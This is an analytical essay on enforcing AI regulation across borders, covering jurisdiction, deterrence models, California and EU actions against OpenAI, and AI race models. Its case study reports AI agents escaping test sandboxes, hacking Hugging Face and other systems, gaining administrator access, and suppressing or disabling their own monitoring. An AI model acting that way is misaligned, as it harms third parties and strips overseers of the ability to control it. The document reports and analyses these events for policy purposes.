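# Enforcing AI rules on companies, on foreign states and on groups outside the law

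## What enforcement requires, and why companies are easier to reach than states or hidden groups

Governments have begun to write rules for frontier developers, the companies and state projects that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. A rule might require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or to report serious accidents. Such rules change behaviour only if somebody can detect violations and impose consequences for them. That work is enforcement, and how well a government does it depends heavily on where the violator is, because a state has police, courts and regulators on its own territory and, with few exceptions, nowhere else. The enforcement asymmetry is the gap between a state's power over its own companies and its power over foreign states or hidden groups.

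In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that the suit concerned an AI agent that had broken out of a test environment in July and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI has to answer the suit because it has offices, staff and money where American court orders take effect. If a foreign defence ministry's laboratory had been running the same agent, the attorney general could still have written a complaint, perhaps just as well founded, but no judge in San Francisco could have switched off the laboratory's servers or made its director testify.

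### Five steps, each of which can fail

Enforcement requires a rule that covers the conduct. The enforcer must then detect the breach, establish who did it with enough confidence to respond (attribution), take custody of people or assets, and impose a penalty that outweighs the gain. If any one of these is missing, enforcement usually fails.

In the Hugging Face hack, enforcement came close to failing at several of these requirements, even though the developer and its regulators were in the same country. California's new law on frontier AI did not require OpenAI to report the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Detection depended on the victim. A group of state attorneys general wrote in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI did not know its agent had escaped until Hugging Face noticed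 the intrusion and told the FBI. OpenAI worked out only afterwards that its own products were responsible, so attribution in effect came from the company responsible for the hack. Custody was easier. Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence that a court can back with punishment, in the August press release *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

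If the foreign laboratory is the culprit, the victim might detect the intrusion just as well, since it can see the intrusion on its own systems. Attribution is harder because nobody can compel the laboratory to check its logs. Custody is impossible unless a suspect travels abroad or keeps money there.

The victim of a hack may complain, but many AI rules concern things that happen unseen inside a data centre, such as skipping a safety test, so someone has to inspect. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that such checking matters both for well-meaning developers, whom competition pushes to neglect security risks, and for malicious actors, who may care little about a rule that nobody enforces. They also note that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can presume that a party refusing to cooperate has something to hide. An agreement can go further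 and make the refusal itself a breach, and a statute can give a domestic regulator the same power. If a state has signed no agreement, the presumption may still be sound but has no legal consequence.

### Making rules, judging and enforcing

Lawyers divide a state's authority, or jurisdiction, into three parts because different limits apply to each. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes its definitions of the three from an influential American restatement of foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to them, mainly through courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance, which in practice means inspecting, seizing and arresting.

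The classic case on the difference is that of the *Lotus*, a French mail steamer that collided with a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas on 2 August 1926. The collision cut the collier in two and killed eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and fined him twenty-two pounds. France protested that only French courts could try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League of Nations-era court at The Hague, which found for Turkey in 1927.

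The judges held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. On its own territory, however, a state has wide freedom to apply its laws and its courts to events abroad. The Turkish penal code of the time, for example, provided for punishing a foreigner who committed a serious offence against a Turk abroad, "provided that he is arrested in Turkey". If the *Lotus* had turned round and sailed to Marseille, Turkish law would still have covered Demons, but Turkey could not have arrested him there.

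Modern law puts some limits on a state's freedom to make rules for foreigners. As Ryngaert explains, the restatement requires a genuine connection between the state and what it regulates, usually through territory, nationality, security or a crime of concern to all states. States still have a lot of room, because the restatement also lets them legislate for conduct with a substantial effect on their territory, as quoted in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a law-school casebook page. In 1993 the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to British reinsurers whose dealings had harmed insurers in the United States, even though Britain already regulated them. A legislature could probably write a rule for a foreign AI laboratory on the same basis if the laboratory's models did serious damage in the legislature's own country.

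Getting the laboratory before a judge is harder. Scholars disagree about how far international law limits civil courts, but the US Constitution also limits American courts. Due process requires a defendant to have sufficient contacts with the country. A court can hear claims of every kind against a foreign company only if the company's ties are so continuous and systematic that it is "essentially at home" there. A developer with no American office, customers or servers might not meet either test.

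### When the defendant is a state

State immunity, the rule that one state's courts generally may not judge another state, is a further barrier. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), a case that Germany brought against Italy over lawsuits about the Second World War. A case note, *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2017), lists the three ways in which the court held that Italy had broken international law: Italian courts had heard individuals' claims over German war crimes of 1943 to 1945, declared similar Greek judgments enforceable in Italy, and taken measures against German public property there. The gravity of the crimes did not remove Germany's immunity, which, as ASIL's *Germany v. Italy* explains, covers a state's public, non-commercial acts even when they amount to international crimes.

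The International Court of Justice also treated immunity from enforcement as separate from immunity from suit. So a plaintiff who wins a case against a government may still be unable to enforce the judgment against a building that the government uses for public purposes.

Immunity has exceptions, and claimants do use them. In June 2026, according to Law360's *Justices Clear Path For Exxon Damages Claim In Cuba Case*, the US Supreme Court held that a federal statute on Cuba's property seizures strips state-owned entities of immunity, which helps Exxon pursue about $1 billion. Law360's *Justices Decline Spain, Russia Sovereign Immunity Cases* describes another route, for creditors holding arbitration awards. Wong (2026), in *China Hires Top U.S. Law Firm*, reported that Hubei province had hired American lawyers to contest a $24.5 billion judgment in a suit over COVID-19. These are all claims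 for money, though, and a damages award years later would not stop a training run. A government selling access to a model might come within the commercial exception, but a secret military training run looks much more like the kind of public act that immunity protects.

### When a penalty deters

Suppose the authorities can reach the violator. Whether the threat of punishment works is then partly arithmetic, which the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that essay, assumes that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write Y for the offender's income from the offence, f for the penalty in money terms and p for the probability of conviction. The expected utility is

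p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For someone indifferent to risk, utility is just money, and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. If obeying the rule would have brought in A, the gain from breaking it is g = Y − A, and the threat deters when

p × f > g.

A government can apparently keep up the expected punishment, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty, by catching fewer offenders and punishing them harder. This saves money on inspectors, and a larger fine on paper costs almost nothing. Becker thought this explained why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined very harsh sentences with low odds of capture. But he also noted a common view among judges that certainty of punishment deters better than severity, which in his model holds only if offenders like taking risks. People who would break an AI rule for the chance of a huge prize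 may well like taking risks.

The severity of a penalty is also limited because nobody can pay more than they own, as Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. In a larger example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because most of those losses would fall on other people. In Shavell's model of strict liability (where the injurer pays whether or not it was careless), parties with very few assets take no care, and care rises only as they have more to lose. Shavell (2005) adds that people whose assets fall short of the potential harm also engage in the risky activity too often.

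Write y for the violator's assets and the condition for a purely financial penalty becomes

p × (the smaller of f and y) > g.

If y is less than g, perfect detection does not help.

The numbers in the following illustration are invented. The firm has a turnover of €20 billion and faces a fine of 3% of that turnover, the maximum rate in the EU's AI Act for providers of general-purpose models. The state's figures are money values assigned to things that have no actual price.

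| Actor | Gain from breaking the rule | Most it stands to lose | Chance of punishment | Expected penalty | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with €20 billion turnover | €150 million | €600 million | 50% | €300 million | Yes |
| Hidden group with €2 million in assets | €5 million | €2 million | 10% | €0.2 million | No |
| State seeking a military capability | €200 billion | €30 billion | 90% | €27 billion | No |

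The firm complies as long as it believes its chance of punishment is above 25%. The group would not comply even if capture were certain, because it would lose €2 million and keep €3 million of benefit. To deter the state, sanctions with the same 90% probability would have to cost it more than €222 billion, and it is hard to see who would impose them.

The firm's compliance is less secure than it looks. If launching first were worth €1 billion, a €600 million fine would not deter the firm even if it were certain to be caught. A domestic regulator would then have to use other powers, such as stopping the launch or making the firm give up the profits, which reduces g directly. The line for the state is the least realistic of the three. People within a government disagree, and sanctions can hurt some of them far more than others, so the history of outside pressure is a better guide than this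 calculation.

Shavell lists remedies for violators with too little to lose. A government can require liability insurance or a minimum level of assets, extend liability to a parent company, regulate safety directly, or threaten prison. These remedies suit a small start-up with a registered address but do much less about a group in hiding, since each depends on an authority that can refuse a licence, inspect a site or make an arrest. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate the "disappearing defendant", whom the authorities cannot catch, from the judgment-proof one, who cannot pay. In the formula, the first is a problem with p and the second is a problem with y, and a clandestine group can easily present both.

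### Four kinds of target

Domestic firms are the easiest to reach because a government has legal power over them at every step. But it often lacks information, since the developer knows far more than the regulator about what its models have been doing.

A regulator's power over a foreign firm depends largely on what the firm keeps in the regulator's territory. A company with local customers and a subsidiary has something to lose. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, fined Uber €290 million for transferring drivers' data to the United States. Aryan Sharma, who discusses that fine in Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), notes that regulators' powers to investigate weaken once data leaves their territory. He argues that some firms operate from permissive jurisdictions and sell into strict ones through intermediaries. This is a form of regulatory arbitrage, the practice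 of moving an activity or its legal form to wherever the rules are lighter. Regulators may also be able to reach such firms through payments, but this is disputed. Ryngaert questions whether merely clearing a dollar transaction through an American bank gives the United States a genuine connection to it.

A state may build the forbidden system itself, or it may only be a safe haven for a private developer doing work that other countries restrict. A state that builds the system has immunity, its own police and often a strong military motive. A developer in a safe haven might be an ordinary company that local police could quickly close if their government wanted them to, so outside governments have to act through the host, using extradition requests, inducements or threats. That may be less hopeless than confronting a state that builds the system, because a host that earns only rent and investment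 from the work plausibly has a smaller g. But the host may also be unable to control what happens on its territory, in which case neither inducements nor threats will work.

Non-state groups, such as criminal gangs or sects, are hard to reach for a different reason. International law does not stop a government from arresting their members on its own soil, but the government has to find them first. The groups may also have few assets and no public reputation to protect. If they operate from a place that no government effectively controls, other governments have nobody to ask for their arrest.

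### Why open courts help at home and hinder abroad

Democratic governments enforce rules in public, and at home this makes their threats more believable. A developer can read the law, see the evidence against it and appeal. It also has some reason to think that obeying will keep it safe, which strengthens the incentive to take care. In Shavell's model, parties under a negligence rule owe nothing if they took proper care, so they start taking it even when their assets are smaller than the harm they could do. Strict liability gives a weaker incentive, because care only lowers the odds of having to pay. The stronger incentive depends on courts that reliably clear careful developers, and a government that punished developers arbitrarily would lose it. Publicity also puts pressure on developers. After the hack OpenAI published technical and independent reports, according to the spokesperson whom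 Boone quotes, and promised to work with the attorney general's office.

The same habits make enforcement across a border harder. A court expects evidence that the defendant can challenge, but the best evidence about a secret foreign project may come from a spy or an intercepted message that no agency wants to reveal. Baker and colleagues list national intelligence as one way to check compliance with an AI agreement, and one that a state may be able to use without anyone's permission, but they warn that other parties find it harder to verify. Secrecy also weakens sabotage as a way to enforce rules, because a government that wants to deny responsibility cannot easily tell the target which rule it broke or what would make the attacks stop. Open force breaches the territorial principle of the *Lotus* case unless a recognised exception applies, and an elected government also has to defend it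 to legislators, journalists and voters. Democracies do sometimes act covertly or forcibly abroad, but that is a much harder decision than sending a subpoena, and ministers will rightly hesitate to take it over a suspected training run.

### The physical side of AI

All of this would apply to tax evasion or drug smuggling as much as to AI, but frontier AI requires an unusual amount of equipment. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and developers finish them in a tolerable time by running specialised chips in parallel in data centres. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips working for several months. Chips in those quantities are expensive, use a lot of power and have to be made or bought, so a government that cannot punish a foreign project may still be able to notice it or deny it the hardware.

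Baker and colleagues caution that a determined state could probably evade technical monitoring of chips until the methods improve. Their approach also deliberately excludes smaller-scale work. A group that downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, can skip initial training, the most expensive stage. It can then run or alter the model on far fewer chips, and the developer cannot recall it.

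## How democratic states enforce AI rules on their own developers

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on 21 July 2026. Within four months, Alabama and California had subpoenaed the company, the European Commission had demanded information from it, and its home state had sued it. No court has yet ruled on the hack, and regulators have had to work hard to get information from the company even though they can visit its offices.

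### California's case

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models took part in an attack of about two and a half days on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code that other developers use. By OpenAI's own account, which Boone reported, its AI got in with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

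Bonta's case is about what OpenAI did before the attack. He alleges that the company deliberately removes safeguards from models while it trains and experiments with them, and that it told the public it strictly controlled these sessions. He says that in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's computers. He also describes later incidents, including intrusions into foreign government databases of health information and an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure in which agents gained administrator access. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

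Bonta relies on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and he argues that OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive. Public nuisance, a much older doctrine, covers conduct that endangers a whole community and lets a court order the defendant to stop. Neither law mentions AI. That helps Bonta, because California's AI statute did not require OpenAI to report the hack, but it also makes the outcome harder to predict. Courts have disagreed about how broadly public nuisance applies. A California appeals court upheld its use against makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's highest court rejected its use against an opioid manufacturer in 2021.

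He wants an injunction that would change how OpenAI works, civil penalties, and the surrender of any profits from the practices he objects to. The size of the penalties is hard to guess because the Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, and a court could count violations in different ways. The maximum would be $200,000 if it counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control once, but $2.5 billion if it instead counted a million misled customers. The injunction probably matters more, since it could apply to the testing itself.

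OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Anthropic's disclosure of similar incidents gives his first point some support, but that point is more relevant to whether California is being fair than to whether the tests were dangerous.

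California Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He now alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. He also accuses the company of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If that is true, a lawsuit is a reasonable next step, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other, and a judge can punish a refusal.

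Other states are also pressing OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a coalition of 15 states seeking answers about the breach. The attorneys general of Florida, Texas and Utah were among those who demanded that OpenAI stop the tests until it could show that it ran them responsibly, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack*. The states' letters do not bind OpenAI as a court order would, but the offices that sent them can go to court. OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety law.

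### The new state laws

That law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations), and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can sue over breaches of these duties, for up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

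The Hugging Face hack exposed a gap in the definition of an incident. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent can therefore break into another company and steal data without triggering a report, as long as nobody is hurt.

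New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators that brought it close to the Californian model. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, which should help enforcement because the office can learn about the companies before an accident happens.

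### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which places duties on providers of general-purpose models and stricter ones on those with the most advanced models. The Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, but the EU has leverage over them because they do business there.

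*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers designed to escalate. The office can demand documents and information. If those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the provider to comply or reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

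The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows evaluators unusually deep access to AI models. They may get a model's source code and its weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour, and may inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for a company to learn the test and prepare for it.

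The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. A provider that withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model faces the same maximum fine as it would for the original breach.

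Companies also have safeguards. The Commission must send its preliminary findings to the provider and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing. The provider can see the documents behind the findings, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see more. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. However, if the Commission finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

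| Law | Enforcer | Maximum financial penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | California attorney general, among others | $2,500 per violation, plus surrender of profits | Suit against OpenAI pending |
| SB 53 | California attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act | New York attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
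| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; Commission assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic |

### Does the AI Act cover a test that went wrong?

The Commission's first serious use of these powers concerns the summer's incidents. Anthropic had said that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. People who spoke to Bloomberg said these could open in December or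 slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a good defence. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market or into service, and both incidents happened during tests. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. Hacking by an agent loose on the internet probably falls outside that definition, because neither company has said that it intended its models to hack anyone.

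However, Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the models' development, sale or use. If everything before release were exempt, the reference to development would have very little effect. The people who spoke to Bloomberg similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also looks weaker once a company gives its staff an unreleased model to use in their work, because the model is then arguably in service. The dispute may depend on whether the duties that OpenAI and Anthropic owe for models already on the market extend to experimental successors. Article 55 concerns risks "at Union level", which may be why the Commission asked whether the breaches affected organisations based in the EU.

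Even if the Commission wins that argument, its strongest remedy, pulling a model from the European market, is poorly suited to this case because the models behind the Hugging Face hack were experimental versions. A Californian injunction could apply directly to how the company tests them.

### What makes a domestic company reachable

All of this depends on OpenAI being an ordinary company, with offices and money within reach of American courts. It keeps records, and destroying them after a subpoena would be a serious offence. Its staff can testify, and some have already spoken publicly. Bonta quotes current and former employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress leads to catastrophic loss of control. OpenAI's sales to paying customers can be the basis for a consumer-protection claim. If it disobeys an injunction, a judge can hold it in contempt.

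A large company also needs the state's permission repeatedly. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Bonta was one of the officials who had to approve the plan. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summarising reporting by POLITICO, notes that the resulting agreement bound the company to security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security. If a company breaks a signed commitment, a prosecutor can rely on that commitment instead of having to persuade a judge that an old nuisance doctrine applies to AI agents.

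### Where domestic enforcement falls short

Regulators still get much of their information from the companies. The figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI, and Bonta says the company will not give him details of the full set. OpenAI's own knowledge may also be incomplete, and a company that hands over every log it has could still give an investigator a misleading picture. Johnson notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has testified to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. According to Boone's account of the complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

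Independent checks require expert staff, and the right to inspect a model's weights is of little use to an office with nobody free to examine them. At the European Commission's AI Office, 40 of the 140 staff work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Christoph cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that the office should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, and adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

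Enforcement also tends to come after the harm. Hugging Face had already been hacked when the subpoenas went out, and a case like California's can take years. Large European cases are slow too. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. AI models change a great deal in that time. Interim measures could shorten the wait, but only once someone has noticed the danger.

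Some penalties are tiny for the companies they target. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $20 billion a year. By the deterrence condition, a fine that size would do nothing to stop a profitable launch. It may still do some good, since a public finding that a company lied about safety could drive away customers and lead to larger lawsuits. European fines can be much larger, although the Commission must keep them proportionate.

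Political will varies as well. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls technical dialogue with companies "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. This is a sensible way to get information from cooperative companies, but it gives reluctant companies more time. In the United States, Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI bill even though OpenAI and Anthropic support it (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Officials may also hesitate to enforce rules for fear that a developer will move elsewhere.

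### Military and national security exemptions

A government's own AI programmes are mostly outside these rules. Article 2(3) of the AI Act (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page) excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. According to *Recital 24* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), the reasons are that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law governs defence.

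The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so a company that sells the same system to hospitals and to an army still has to meet the civilian rules for its civilian business. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security, which the Act exempts, is hard to separate from public security, which it covers. A police force using AI to look for terrorists could plausibly claim either purpose.

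The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. It provides for reports and meetings between governments but no fines. In the United States, the Constitution prevents states such as California and New York from regulating the federal government's own operations. A democracy that trained a dangerous model in a military laboratory would therefore face almost none of the enforcement that OpenAI faces, unless its legislature had written separate rules for the armed forces.

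### When a company tries to restrain the government

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to limit how the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, used its Claude models. The department had been using the models under an agreement worth up to $200 million, and wanted the right to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that attack without human involvement.

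On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit to sabotage American systems. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department of War the same night.

Anthropic sued in March, and later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different statute while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

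The courts could at least partly protect a company from punishment, but Lin's order did not require the department to accept Anthropic's limits or keep buying from it. The company could rely only on its contract and on refusing to supply, which achieves little when a rival is ready to sign. The department also had a serious argument that an elected government should decide how its armed forces use lawful tools, without a private supplier having a veto. But that leaves the law as the only limit, and the executive branch has a large say in how the law applies to its own secret programmes. Congress could write Anthropic's two restrictions into statute, but its committees and the department's inspector general would then have to find out whether the military was obeying them, and much of the evidence would be classified.

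## The view that rules binding only the compliant defeat themselves

On one view, AI rules that slow only law-abiding developers increase the total risk, because the lead passes to less careful people whom no democratic regulator can reach. If California wins its case and OpenAI has to slow its testing, for example, a laboratory in Shanghai would not have to do the same.

A rule that binds only the compliant defeats itself only if it delays the careful developer significantly, a rival is close enough to use the delay, and that rival would be more dangerous in the lead than the careful developer was. All three conditions might hold for a two-year pause but not for a duty to report accidents.

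### Who holds it

President Trump is the view's most powerful supporter. In November 2026 he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", but he objected to any regulation that would leave America in "a deep second position" to China, which he claimed had no such limits (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Later that month he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). In September he had suggested that winning the AI race would itself help with the risks, because "whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026).

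Developers have made this argument for years, usually by saying that somebody else would build the technology anyway. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries with different values. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2024 that "This technology is going to be used by our adversaries." Both men benefit from light regulation, though that doesn't make them wrong. Their positions have since shifted somewhat. In September 2026 Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman publicly agreed. That is consistent with the older argument if everyone slows down together.

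### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition can reduce safety when n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

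Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If all of them choose the same safety level, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises that chance by ε/µ. Beating a rival who would have succeeded is worth s × e, so the trim gains the team εse/µ. But it also costs ε/n, because the team might have won anyway and would now have a more dangerous AI. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost, which gives

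s = µ / (e × n), or 1 if that is smaller.

Teams choose lower safety levels as the number of competing teams grows. When µ and e both equal 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 if there are two of them and 0.2 if there are five.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. It would rather lose if that gives it less than s(1 − e), the value to it of the leader's success. The leader can therefore hold off the challenge with a safety level of

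s = Δ / e, or 1 if that is smaller.

At e = 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6. If the advantage narrows to 0.3, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.3.

These are the chances of disaster that the model's formulas give when µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
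| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous in every row. However, adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

Armstrong and colleagues' model can be extended to include a law that binds only the leader, a case they did not analyse. Suppose there are two teams with e = 1 and known capabilities, and the law forces the leader to choose complete safety. The runner-up can then win with a safety level just under 1 − Δ, where Δ is the leader's advantage, so the chance of disaster is about Δ, compared with 1 − Δ without the law. If the leader's advantage is 0.3, the law reduces the chance of disaster from 70% to 30%, because the rival no longer has to take as much risk to win. If the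 advantage is 0.6, the law raises the chance from 40% to 60%.

In this model, a one-sided rule can raise the total risk, but only when the lead is fairly large. The leader loses the race in both examples, which is what Trump objects to. People who hold this view often treat losing the race and raising the total risk as the same complaint, though they are different.

The example assumes that the rival fears a disaster as much as the leader does. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same attitude to risk, so their model omits the most important claim here, that the unregulated developers are the reckless ones. A rival that took no precautions would cause a disaster whenever it won. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, that only the winner can cause harm, and that each team chooses its safety level once.

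### What rivals do when one developer holds back

A newer model has a less dramatic result. In the main case of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), restraint by one laboratory lowers the risk of catastrophe, but only weakly. The model has three laboratories that each add to this shared risk and divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. When one adopts a much slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the risk reduction that the same rule would bring if it bound everyone. The rivals barely react to small amounts of restraint, and they could even speed up if the prize for winning were smaller compared with what each laboratory would keep anyway. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and the model covers only domestic competitors, so it is a poor guide to how Beijing would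 respond.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also offers some evidence, from 338 participants who played a simplified race in pairs. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half, but Unsafe choices added to the player's own risk of a setback. Both preregistered hypotheses, about the level of risk and players' attitudes to it, failed. In exploratory analyses, players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and this link was robust. Being behind also seemed to make players less careful, but that link was borderline, reaching statistical significance in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

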